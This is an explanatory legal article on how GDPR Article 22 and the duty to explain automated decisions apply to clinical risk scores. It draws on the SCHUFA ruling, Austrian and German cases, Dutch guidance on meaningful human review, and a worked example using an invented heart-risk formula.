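# Automated decisions and the right to an explanation under the GDPR: how Article 22 applies to clinical risk scores

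## The legal rules and the risk scores they may cover

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) is the European Union's general law on personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Article 22 restricts automated decisions that have serious effects on people and involve no meaningful human participation. Articles 13, 14 and 15 add a duty to tell people how such decisions are made. The usual examples come from lending and recruitment, but hospitals and health authorities also score people. A clinical risk score is a number computed from a patient's data that estimates the chance of a health outcome, such as a heart attack, or the need for care.

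Suppose a prevention clinic writes to offer an appointment to everyone whose clinical risk score is high enough. A 60-year-old patient with diabetes and raised blood pressure scores slightly too low and gets no letter. Depending on how a few lines of the GDPR apply, this patient may be able to demand an explanation or a fresh review by a person, and may even be able to argue that the clinic should not have left the decision to a score. The patient cannot use the GDPR to demand the appointment itself, because it is a law about data and gives nobody a right to care.

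### What Article 22 provides

Under Article 22(1), people have a right not to be subject to decisions that rest on automated processing alone, which can include profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit scoring company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has one of these effects. The rest of the GDPR still applies if these conditions are not met.

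National judges send their questions about EU law to the Court of Justice of the EU. The Court's answer binds the judge who asked and other national courts that face a similar issue, but the Court does not decide the dispute itself, according to its press notice.

Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, including health. A clinical risk score therefore counts as profiling almost by definition, but that alone does not bring it under Article 22. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Working Party, a European advisory body on data protection, distinguish profiling from automated decision-making. A speeding fine based purely on camera evidence is an automated decision but need not involve profiling. A bank that checks a credit score before a member of staff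 properly considers the mortgage application uses profiling, but a person makes the decision.

Article 22(2) contains three exceptions to the rule. The controller is the body that decides why and how to process personal data, here the clinic or the health authority that runs it. It may take a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on contract or consent must also provide safeguards under Article 22(3). At a minimum, the person must be able to have a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision.

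Article 22(4) complicates automated decisions in medicine because it restricts the use of special category data, which include health data and receive extra protection under Article 9. Even where one of the three exceptions applies, the controller may not base the decision on such data unless the person has explicitly consented to their use or the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law. Suitable safeguards must be in place in either case. Article 22(4) does not include the health care ground in Article 9(2)(h), which covers diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services. A clinic may therefore have a legal ground for holding a blood pressure reading but no ground for letting software make a decision based on it.

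The lawyer Thomas Helbing, in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, describes these rules as a tiered test. The processing first needs an ordinary legal basis under Article 6, or Article 9 for sensitive data. Even with that basis, Article 22(1) forbids a fully automated decision unless an exception under Article 22(2) applies. So a clinic cannot answer a complaint under Article 22 by citing its general permission to handle patient records.

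### The information owed to the patient

The GDPR states the duty to explain three times, in the same words. The controller must disclose the existence of automated decision-making covered by Article 22 and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for the person.

The three provisions differ in their timing:

- Article 13(2)(f) applies when the clinic collects data from the patient. The information is due at that moment, and the patient need not ask for it.
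- Article 14(2)(g) applies when the data come from somewhere else, such as a laboratory or another doctor's records. The clinic has a reasonable period, at most one month, and again the patient need not ask. There are exceptions, including one for data that must stay confidential under a duty of professional secrecy.
- Article 15(1)(h) belongs to the right of access, so here the patient does have to ask. The clinic normally has a month to respond, and can take two more if the requests are complex or numerous.

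When a clinic collects a patient's data, it has usually not computed a score, so it can only describe its scoring in general terms. A patient can make a request under Article 15 after the score exists, which makes Article 15 the most useful of the three for someone who has already missed out on an invitation. Article 12 requires the answer to be concise, intelligible, in plain language and, as a rule, free of charge.

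All three provisions tie the duty to Article 22 decisions with the phrase "at least in those cases", so it is arguable whether the duty also covers scores that only advise a doctor. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), another credit case, the Court of Justice of the EU considered how much detail "meaningful" information must contain.

None of these articles contains the words "right to an explanation". The closest wording is in recital 71, one of the numbered paragraphs before the articles that set out the legislators' reasons. Recital 71 repeats the safeguards of Article 22(3) and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". It also states that controllers should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, correct factors that make the data inaccurate, and prevent discrimination on grounds that include genetic and health status. Under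 the same recital, solely automated decisions of this kind should not concern a child.

A recital guides the interpretation of the articles but does not bind anyone by itself, so a patient who had only recital 71 to rely on would have no enforceable right. Recital 71 still matters because the Court of Justice of the EU used it in *OQ v Land Hessen* to support a broad meaning of "decision" and to work out which safeguards a national law must contain if it authorises automated decisions.

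### A right that works as a prohibition

Article 22(1) is worded as a right, and people usually have to invoke a right for it to apply. On that reading, a clinic could use software to make decisions about everyone until somebody objected.

Regulators initially read Article 22 differently. In IAPP's *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision making*, an article from a professional association for privacy specialists, Elle Todd of the law firm CMS contrasted the European guidelines, then still in draft, with the UK regulator's approach. Todd understood the UK regulator to be describing a right that a person may exercise, whereas the European draft barred controllers from making automated decisions unless an exception applied. PANELFIT's *Right not to be Subject to Automated Decision-Making*, guidance for researchers, also calls the nature of Article 22 a much-debated question.

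The Article 29 Working Party kept its reading of Article 22 as a prohibition in its final guidelines. It argues that Recital 71 lists the situations in which automated decision-making "should be allowed", and that such a list makes little sense unless the practice is otherwise forbidden. It also argues that a prohibition protects people whether or not they act. Thomas Helbing explains that if Article 22 were only a right people had to invoke, companies could count on them not knowing about it or not enforcing it. Helbing also points to Article 22(4), which is worded as a ban and does not depend on anyone's request.

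The Court of Justice of the EU has since taken the same view, which settles the point for national courts. It held that Article 22(1) lays down "a prohibition in principle" and that a breach does not depend on the individual invoking it.

The difference matters more for invitations than for loans. Someone whose bank turns down a loan application knows about it and can complain, but a patient who receives no letter may never learn that there was a list. A right that depended on a request would help that patient very little.

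The 2016 wording of Article 22 still applies, but it could change. The European Commission has proposed a package of amendments to EU digital law, the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of the member states' first compromise text no longer included this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

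Because the prohibition in Article 22 applies without a request, the controller has to work out before it starts whether the article covers its plans. It does this through a data protection impact assessment, which analyses the risks that planned processing creates for people and the measures against them. Article 35 requires an assessment wherever the risk is likely to be high, and specifically for large-scale processing of health data. According to recital 91, an individual doctor's processing of patients' data does not count as large scale, but a regional invitation programme probably would. The Article 29 Working Party wants the assessment to record how much humans take part in the decision, and at what stage.

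If the controller misapplies the rules, the patient can complain to the supervisory authority, the national regulator that enforces the GDPR. In Ireland, this is the Data Protection Commission. Its public guidance, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, contains both readings of Article 22. It first presents the article as a right, then as a prohibition, with such processing permitted only under the three exceptions.

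### How a clinical risk score works

Statisticians build a risk score from the records of past patients whose later health is known. They look for features associated with the outcome, such as age or blood pressure, and give each one a weight based on the strength of that association. For a new patient, a computer multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. People choose the threshold, which is the score that triggers an action such as sending an invitation, raising an alert or adding the patient to a list. A clinic with more appointments to offer could lower the threshold without changing anything else in the score.

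Clinical risk scores apply the logic of credit scoring to illness. The Court of Justice of the EU described SCHUFA's method as assuming that you can predict a person's behaviour by placing them in a group of people with comparable characteristics whose behaviour is known. A clinical score can therefore be accurate for a patient who never falls ill. The Article 29 Working Party gives the example of a doctor's surgery whose computer places someone in the group most likely to get heart disease. If that person never gets heart disease, the profile was not necessarily inaccurate, because it indicated only that the disease was more likely.

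The invented score below illustrates the steps. Its weights keep the arithmetic easy, and nobody should use them on a real patient. The score predicts a heart attack or stroke within ten years.

Log-odds = −6.0 + 0.05 × age + 0.02 × (systolic blood pressure − 120) + 0.7 if a smoker + 0.8 if diabetic

Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Statisticians add effects together on this scale because log-odds can take any value, whereas a probability must be between 0 and 1.

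The patient who got no letter is 60, has a systolic pressure of 150 and has diabetes. The record contains no entry for smoking.

| Input | Patient's value | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | same for everyone | −6.0 |
| Age | 60 | +3.0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 150 | +0.6 |
| Smoking | none recorded | 0 |
| Diabetes | yes | +0.8 |
| Total | | −1.6 |

The probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). The patient's log-odds are −1.6, so the risk is 1 / (1 + e^1.6), or 1 / 5.95, which is 16.8%. The clinic's threshold for an invitation is 20%, or log-odds of about −1.39. The patient's log-odds are about 0.21 below that, so the clinic's system sends no invitation.

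The zero in the smoking row can mean either that the patient has never smoked or that nobody asked, because the formula adds nothing to the score in either case.

A weight is also harder to interpret than it looks. Diabetes always adds 0.8 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2, but its effect on the risk itself depends on the patient's other risk factors. Without diabetes, this patient's risk would be 8.3%, so the diagnosis adds 8.5 percentage points. For a 40-year-old non-smoker with a blood pressure of 120, the same diagnosis raises the risk from 1.8% to 3.9%, an increase of only 2.1 points. Telling either patient that "diabetes adds 0.8" would be accurate, but most patients would learn nothing from it.

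Anyone with a short risk formula, the patient's data and a calculator can check the score and see what each input contributed. This is usually not possible with a machine-learned model. Such a model might combine hundreds of decision trees or pass the inputs through a neural network with millions of parameters. The influence of blood pressure may then depend on age, medication and a dozen other entries in the record, so no single weight describes it. The two kinds of score differ in whether a person can follow the steps from the data to the result, not in whether a computer was involved, since statisticians also use computers to fit the weights of a short formula. A formula that is easy to follow may still be unpublished, because a company can keep even five lines secret.

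A model's complexity does not affect whether Article 22 applies. Thomas Helbing points out that a simple if-then rule can produce an automated decision just as a complex model can, because the test is whether the decision is made without further human involvement. Complexity becomes a problem later, when the controller has to explain the result.

### Three uses of the same score

How the clinic uses the number does make a difference. In the mildest case, a doctor sees the 16.8% on a screen during an appointment, asks about family history and smoking, and decides what to offer. According to the Article 29 Working Party, a decision is not based solely on automated processing if a human reviews the automated recommendation and takes account of other factors in making the final decision.

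A score can also filter whom a clinician sees. Suppose the software gives a nurse a list of everyone at or above 20%, and the nurse goes through their records and decides whom to invite. The patient at 16.8% is not on the list, so the nurse never opens that record. Thomas Helbing counts pre-sorting as mere decision support, provided the selection is not itself the final decision. That condition seems easy to meet for the people on the list, but it is hard to see which person made the decision about those left off it.

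Finally, the score can trigger an action by itself. The software in the invented clinic, for example, computes the risks and sends letters only to people at or above the threshold. The clinic's patient would have fared no better under the nurse's list, since in both cases no letter arrives and no member of staff looks at the record.

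## When a score counts as a decision

A clinic that works from such a list can argue that its software only produces numbers and that the nurse makes the decisions. SCHUFA made much the same argument about its credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* and lost on that point. A hospital may have a better argument than a credit agency because doctors and nurses usually know more about a patient than a score contains, but it still has to show that they use that knowledge.

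### The SCHUFA case

A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also said that it only sent information to its business partners, who made the decisions about contracts.

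OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse in 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

On 7 December 2023 the Court answered that it is. It went through the three conditions of Article 22(1) in turn:

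- **A decision.** The GDPR does not define the word. Recital 71 mentions that a decision "may include a measure", and the Court concluded that the concept covers many kinds of act that can affect a person. It is broad enough to include a probability that someone will repay a loan.
- **Based solely on automated processing.** The Court dealt with this in one paragraph. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question from Wiesbaden already described the score as automated.
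- **Legal or similarly significant effects.** The Court relied on a factual finding by the Wiesbaden court. When a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a score that is too low leads to a refusal in almost all cases.

Whether Article 22 applies depends on whether the Court examined the bank's refusal or SCHUFA's score. If the refusal is the only decision, a loan officer who takes a real part in it can bring it outside Article 22. But if the score is itself a decision, SCHUFA makes that decision before the loan officer is involved, and the officer's role matters only as evidence of how strongly the bank relies on the score.

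The English text of the judgment describes that reliance in two ways, saying that the bank "draws strongly" on the score and that the score plays "a determining role". German was the language of the case, and the German text uses *maßgeblich* in both places, a word closer to "decisive" than to "strong". German and Austrian courts therefore tend to ask whether a score was decisive, which is harder to prove than strong reliance.

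The ruling meant that SCHUFA could lawfully produce credit scores only under one of the exceptions in Article 22(2), and the only possible basis for one was a German statute on scoring. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about that statute, partly because it regulates how companies use scores and not how agencies produce them. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the statute qualified.

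### The gap the Court wanted to close

The Court refused to treat scoring as mere preparation for the lender's decision, because people like OQ would then be unable to get an explanation from either the agency or the lender. The agency knows how it calculated the score, but it could argue that it had made no decision and so had no duty to explain under Article 15(1)(h). The lender would have that duty but generally does not have the information. The exceptions and safeguards of Article 22 would also not apply to the agency, even though its score largely determined the outcome. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and warned that companies could circumvent Article 22.

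According to a 2023 commentary on the legal website Verfassungsblog, it is less clear that a score is a decision at all, because the Court's answer rests on the Wiesbaden court's account of how banks behave. Whether the agency has made a decision therefore depends on what somebody else does later. Suppose that SCHUFA sends the same score to two lenders. One rejects everybody below a fixed value, while the other treats the score as one factor among several. SCHUFA has made a decision only in the first case, and it may not know which lender is which.

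The argument from the gap is also weaker than it looks, because a court could instead require lenders to obtain the explanation from the agency and pass it on. That would avoid calling a score a decision when a score alone does not result in a refusal. But the agency could then score people without meeting any of the conditions in Article 22, which the Court also wanted to prevent.

The judgment also contains no test for reliance. Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* raises the question of what "draws strongly" means in practice and which features would show it. The only measure in the judgment is "almost all cases", and the Court did not present it as a minimum.

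### Enforcement against KSV1870 and in Hamburg

In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), applied the ruling to the credit agency KSV1870 and to an energy company that used its scores. An agent had applied to the energy company for an electricity and gas contract on the complainant's behalf. Within a minute, the company sent one email welcoming its new customer and another rejecting the application for poor creditworthiness. The company's later letter suggested that it automatically turned down anyone with a risk value of 400 or more. The authority noted that no person could check an application, query a database, reach a decision and write a message in one minute.

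KSV1870 argued, as SCHUFA had, that it only supplied a number and had no power over the outcome. But the authority found that the score was a decisive criterion for the rejection, and perhaps the only one, so the complainant had been subject to two automated decisions, one by each company. KSV1870 also objected that the Court of Justice had not yet ruled at the time of the rejection. The authority replied that the Court's interpretation applies to earlier events too.

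Only the energy company, however, could rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. It received at least 6,000 applications a month, and the authority calculated that checking each one manually for half an hour would take 3,000 hours a month, the work of about 18 full-time employees. KSV1870 had no contract with the complainant, no consent and no law that authorised its scoring. The authority banned it from calculating payment scores about the complainant for use in automated decisions, unless the complainant consents.

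Both companies had also failed to explain themselves, and the energy company had largely referred the complainant to KSV1870's information about the score. The authority ordered each company to provide a full explanation within four weeks and held both to the same standard. A company that buys scores therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that only the supplier understands them, although the Court of Justice had described that situation.

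The Hamburg decision concerned the explanation more than the score. In its press release *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the city's data protection authority, HmbBfDI, stresses that a company must give applicants meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The authority fined a company over this duty but reduced the fine considerably because the company had cooperated and improved its procedures. The company accepted the fine. datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* presents the Austrian and Hamburg decisions together as applications of the SCHUFA ruling to the credit and financial sectors. Only the Austrian decision helps to establish when reliance on another company's score is strong enough for the score to count as a decision.

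### How courts have read "draws strongly"

German courts disagree about who has to prove that a decision relied on a score. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), LG Bayreuth, a regional court, presumed that a client who pays for an agency's scores is decisively influenced by them, unless the evidence shows otherwise. In medicine, the same presumption would apply to almost every risk tool a hospital buys. But paying for a score shows only that the hospital finds it useful, not that the score decisively influences its decisions.

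The Munich Higher Regional Court (OLG München) took a narrower view in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), requiring a person who wants an injunction against automated scoring to set out a decision that rested decisively on the score.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since confirmed a similar requirement for the right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). A mail-order company had looked up a customer's credit score in 2019, and the data protection authority ordered the credit agency to explain the score. A lower court dismissed the agency's appeal because a poor score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by instalments or on account. The agency objected to answering for a decision it might have influenced "somehow, somewhere, at some time". The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled the lower court's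 judgment in June 2026 because that court had established only that a decision about this customer was possible, not that anyone had made one. The judgment follows a line of rulings that the Verwaltungsgerichtshof began in December 2025.

This requirement is hard to meet for patients who never hear of a decision. The patient at 16.8% would first have to find out that the clinic had sent invitations on a certain day and applied a threshold. After that, the clinic's records should be enough to identify a concrete decision.

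The Court of Justice may have to return to the subject. *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) notes a further request for a ruling on automated credit scoring.

### Advisers who have the final say

The closest precedent for a clinician is an Austrian case about job seekers. Austria's public employment service developed a system called AMAS to estimate each job seeker's chance of finding work. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the system used data such as age, education and health impairments to put people into three groups. Those with the lowest chances could not get expensive specialised training. An adviser met each job seeker and had the final say on which group they were in.

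Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023) held that the score could still be an automated decision even though the adviser had the final say, as the bank did in the SCHUFA case. The employment service had trained its advisers not to adopt the result without question. The court accepted that this training might show that the grouping did not depend on the score alone, but it did not rule out that the score was decisive. Nobody had established which other factors the advisers considered, or how much weight they gave them, so the case had to go back to the lower court.

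In September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court found that the score was not decisive. PPC Land reports that advisers were authorised, and in some cases obliged, to depart from the calculated value, and that the employment service monitored whether they did. The ruling came too late to save the project because the service had already deleted its data, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

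AMAS matters for hospitals because it differs from a credit score in two ways. No contract depended on it, and no outside agency was involved, since the employment service both produced and used the score. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof still applied the SCHUFA reasoning, looking at what the advisers did with the score rather than what their job description allowed. The details of adequate human review fall under the next condition of Article 22, but some evidence of that review is already needed here to show that a score was not decisive.

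### Does the reasoning carry over to medicine?

Read literally, the SCHUFA ruling covers only credit agencies' scores of a person's ability to pay, when those scores are used to decide on contracts. But the Court of Justice defines "decision" much more broadly, and the Austrian employment case shows that other courts are willing to apply that definition outside credit scoring. The Court of Justice has not yet applied it to a clinical risk score.

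Both kinds of score are profiling, so the calculation itself creates no obstacle. *The future regulation of artificial intelligence systems in healthcare services* points out that sorting patients by age or gender, without any prediction, is not profiling. A clinic that invites everyone over 60 is not profiling its patients, but one that invites everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20% is.

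The analogy is weaker here because a doctor can examine the patient and ask questions, while a bank that receives an online application may know little about the applicant apart from the score and a few entries on a form. The 60-year-old patient's record has no entry for smoking. If the doctor asks and learns that the patient smokes, the log-odds rise from −1.6 to −0.9 and the risk from 16.8% to 28.9%, well above the clinic's threshold. A doctor who offers an appointment on that basis has not drawn strongly on the original score.

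It is also harder in medicine to tell how much anyone relies on a score. Doctors see the same blood pressure and diabetes diagnosis that the formula uses, so they would often agree with the score even if they never saw it. If doctors act in line with a score in 95% of cases, the rate resembles the "almost all cases" of the SCHUFA judgment, but a hospital that records only this rate cannot show whether its doctors follow the score or reach the same conclusion independently. A better test is to look at cases in which a doctor's own findings conflict with the score, or to compare what doctors do with and without it.

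Unlike a bank's software, clinicians also have a professional duty to judge for themselves. That duty makes independent judgement more likely but does not prove that it took place. A nurse with 300 names to review in an afternoon has the same duty as a doctor with one patient, but much less time per patient to fulfil it.

### Van Kolfschooten's case for including advisory tools

The legal scholar Hannah van Kolfschooten (2024) argues in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* that the SCHUFA ruling may extend to medical tools that only make recommendations. Because EU health law gives patients no specific right to refuse automated medical decisions, she asks whether Article 22 could provide something similar.

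Van Kolfschooten's main example is a system that advises whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. A health professional chooses the participants, just as a bank chooses its borrowers. If the Court of Justice can treat a credit score as a decision even though a bank acts on it later, the trial advice can be a decision too. She also cites the Advocate General, who gives the Court an independent opinion before it rules. In his view, an output with a decisive influence on the result remains the basis of an automated decision even if someone else takes the final step.

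Van Kolfschooten is more cautious about the word "solely". Software might classify a skin lesion as benign or malignant, but the doctor can look at the same image and disagree. There is also evidence of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over one's own. She describes a study of doctors who read mammograms with computer assistance. When an image was ambiguous and the computer had not marked anything, some took this as reassurance that they need not call the patient back. She concludes that a broad reading of "solely" is "not unthinkable", but that the SCHUFA judgment does not settle the question.

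Her "health-conformant" reading would interpret Article 22 in light of the values behind patients' rights, such as autonomy and physical integrity. It would give patients rights and safeguards that depend on the circumstances, rather than ban automated medical decisions outright.

There are good arguments against going this far. Van Kolfschooten herself accepts that health professionals do not necessarily follow a tool blindly, and that the answer will probably differ from case to case. The word "solely" in Article 22 would also exclude little if every piece of advice that a doctor takes seriously counted as a decision of its own.

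The test of reliance also has the odd effect that improving a tool makes Article 22 more likely to prohibit its use without an exception, because doctors have more reason to follow an accurate tool than a poor one. The same reasoning could extend to laboratory tests. An analyser measures a patient's blood sugar automatically, and doctors rely heavily on the reading when they diagnose diabetes, but hardly anyone would call the reading a decision about the patient. A court could not distinguish the reading from a risk score just by saying that the analyser measures something while the score evaluates a person, because Article 22(1) covers automated processing "including profiling" and so is not limited to evaluations.

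The argument for applying Article 22 to advisory tools is strongest when a tool determines which patients a professional sees at all. A doctor who sees the patient can notice that the score is wrong, but nobody gets that chance if the software has already filtered the patient out.

### When the hospital computes the score itself

Suppose a hospital runs the prevention clinic and calculates the invented score on its own computers. If the software also sends the letters, the hospital can tell that the decision is automated without relying on the SCHUFA judgment, because there is no later human act that could count as the decision.

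The nurse's list is less straightforward. For patients at or above 20%, the nurse reads the records and may decide against an invitation, so the score is one consideration among several. For patients below 20%, the hospital always follows the score, which is more often than the banks did in the SCHUFA case. The same score can therefore be a decision about patients left off the list and only an aid to judgement for those on it. The overall rate at which the nurse departs from the score would hide this difference, because every departure concerns a patient at or above the threshold.

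The hospital could have the nurse also read some records below the threshold, for example those between 15% and 20%. The patient at 16.8% would then get a human review, but the score would still be decisive for patients below 15%, such as one at 14%.

When a doctor sees the 16.8% score in a consultation, alongside the rest of the patient's record, the score is probably not a decision. To argue that it is, the patient would need evidence that doctors at this hospital rarely offer anything to people below 20%, whatever else they find. Even if a score counts as a decision, Article 22 applies only if the effect on the patient is significant enough, and it is difficult to establish whether a missing invitation meets that condition.

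### When a supplier computes it

When an outside supplier provides the risk score, it can be less clear who owes the duties under Article 22. The GDPR places them on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to use the patients' data, regardless of who wrote the formula. Many software suppliers are instead processors, companies that handle personal data on a controller's behalf and on its instructions.

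| Arrangement | Controller | Who owes the Article 22 duties |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital runs purchased software on its own computers | Hospital | Hospital; the supplier handles no patient data |
| The supplier calculates scores on the hospital's instructions | Hospital, with the supplier as processor | Hospital; the supplier must help it respond to patients |
| The supplier scores people from its own database and sells the results | Supplier for the score, hospital for its own use of it | Hospital for its own automated decisions; supplier too if the hospital draws strongly on the score |

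The SCHUFA case involved an independent database. The lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 falls on the agency "rather than just on the lender". Like KSV1870, a medical supplier of this kind would have no contract with the person it scores, so it would need the patient's explicit consent or a law that authorises its scoring.

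Under Article 22(4), a contract is not enough to justify an automated decision based on health data. The invented score uses such data, namely a diabetes diagnosis and a blood pressure reading. The hospital therefore could not justify automated decisions just by arguing that it needed them to handle thousands of records, whereas the energy company in the Austrian case could argue that it needed them to handle thousands of contracts.

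The other two arrangements have the same gap in protection that worried the Court of Justice. The hospital owes the patient an explanation, but the supplier may be the only one who knows that diabetes adds 0.8 to the log-odds. The Court closed the gap in the SCHUFA case by making the agency directly answerable to OQ, which it could do because SCHUFA was itself a controller. A patient has no right of access against a company that only sold the software or a processor that follows the hospital's instructions.

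Under Article 28, a processor must help the hospital answer requests from patients. It becomes a controller if it starts to decide for itself what the data are for, for instance by using the hospital's records to produce scores for an insurer. A company that only sells software has neither a processor's obligations nor a controller's, because it processes no personal data. The hospital can get the weights from such a company only if its contract says so, and it should settle this before it buys the software. After the KSV1870 decision, the hospital would be unwise to rely on referring patients to the supplier.

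The contract should also specify what the supplier sends back. If the nurse sees "16.8%, threshold 20%, smoking not recorded", she can tell that the score is close to the threshold and that smoking status is missing. If the supplier returns only "no invitation", she has nothing to assess, and the hospital will find it hard to deny that it draws strongly on the result.

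## How much a human must do

Suppose the supplier returns "16.8%, threshold 20%, smoking not recorded". If the nurse phones the patient to ask about smoking, a person has taken part in the decision. But if she just clicks "confirm" on each of 300 such results, the decisions are still based solely on automated processing, even with her name on them. Most real reviews fall between these two cases, and no article of the GDPR specifies how much the nurse must do to count as taking part in the decision.

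### What makes a review meaningful

The Article 29 Working Party said in its guidelines, revised in February 2018, that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture", so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

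The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to turn those sentences into practical guidance for organisations. It consulted on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and announced the final guidance that July in a press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The guidance consists of examples and questions, and the draft warns readers not to treat it as a checklist. Dutch hospitals still have good reason to read it, because the authority decides whether to fine them.

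A reviewer must be able to overrule the score. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final guidance calls for genuine authority to override decisions, which formal permission alone may not provide. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for the EU's own institutions, points out that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. A law firm's summary, Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, describes one of the EDPS's examples, Poland's job centres, which used an algorithm to sort job seekers between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could formally override the result, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from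 the organisation often kept them from doing so.

In the invented clinic, it would help to check whether overruling a score takes more work than accepting it. If the nurse can accept a score with one click but needs a form and a manager's signature to invite someone below the threshold, she has the authority to overrule the score but little reason to do so.

Under the Dutch draft, reviewers should be able to judge whether the data behind the score are enough or whether they need other information. If they cannot make that judgement, the decision may still count as solely automated. One of the draft's examples is an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. The empty field can lead to a wrong result from an algorithm, but a human reviewer can find out why it is empty.

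The missing smoking entry is a gap of the same kind. Smoking adds 0.7 to the log-odds, which is enough to move any patient with a score of about 11% or more past the 20% threshold. The nurse could therefore usefully check every record that has no smoking entry and a score between 11% and 20%. A patient at 12% with no recorded smoking status may belong on the list, whereas the same check would change nothing for a patient at 19% with a complete record.

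More information is not always better. The draft reminds controllers that they should not process more personal data than they need (data minimisation) and that special restrictions apply to sensitive data. Some people will also resent the extra questions.

A medical qualification does not by itself make someone competent to review a score. Digital Policy Alert reports that, under the final guidance, reviewers should have adequate AI literacy. For the invented score, this would include knowing that the formula counts a patient as a non-smoker if the smoking field is blank, and that it has no input for family history. A doctor who does not know this cannot tell when the score is likely to be wrong.

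Even a knowledgeable reviewer may defer to a score. The Dutch draft gives the example of a recruiter who leaves an interview convinced that the applicant lacks leadership qualities, although an algorithm has given the applicant a 9 based on the cover letter. The recruiter starts to doubt this impression because it is hard to put into words, while the 9 looks precise. A doctor who thinks a patient looks ill but sees a reassuring risk score of 4% is in much the same position.

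Reviewers also need time. The Dutch press release cites time constraints as one factor that can affect the outcome, and Digital Policy Alert lists manageable workloads among the requirements. A minimum review time would be hard to set, because a complete record with a score of 2% takes less time to read than a long history full of gaps. But speed can show that no review took place. In the KSV1870 case, the Austrian authority inferred from a rejection within one minute that nobody had checked the application.

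Finally, the hospital needs evidence that reviewers actually overrule the score. According to Digital Policy Alert, the final guidance recommends monitoring override rates. But like the rate at which doctors agree with a score, the override rate alone does not show whether anyone is properly reviewing the score.

The hospital could check whether the nurse reads the records by mixing in some test records. Suppose she reviews 200 records that score below the 20% threshold, and in 10 of them the smoking field is blank but a doctor's note mentions that the patient smokes, which would raise the score above the threshold. If she reads the records, she should catch most of the 10. If she catches none, she fails the test, however often she overrules the score elsewhere.

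### Before the decision and after it

The legal effect of human review depends on when it happens. If a person meaningfully reviews a decision before it takes effect, the decision is not solely automated, so Article 22 does not apply and the controller does not need one of its exceptions.

The human intervention in Article 22(3) is a safeguard for someone who has already been subject to a lawful automated decision and asks for a person to review it. The decision still counts as automated, so the controller must have had an exception from the start. A hospital that lets software send its invitations cannot make the practice lawful by adding a complaints line.

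For the later review, the Article 29 Working Party still wants a reviewer who has the authority to change the decision and who thoroughly assesses all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. If the patient who scored 16.8% asks for a review and mentions smoking, the reviewer cannot simply confirm that the software calculated correctly. Including smoking raises the score to 28.9%. The Dutch draft focuses on human involvement before the decision, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers its components relevant to later reviews too.

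A reviewer who checks only complaints may correct every mistake that patients report and still miss the others. A nurse who reads records before the letters go out can catch errors about patients who would never have complained.

The Article 29 Working Party accepts that a controller with no exception available may significantly increase human intervention until the process is no longer fully automated. This is a legitimate way to avoid Article 22, but the patient then loses the rights in Article 22(3) to obtain human intervention and contest the decision, and possibly the right to an explanation.

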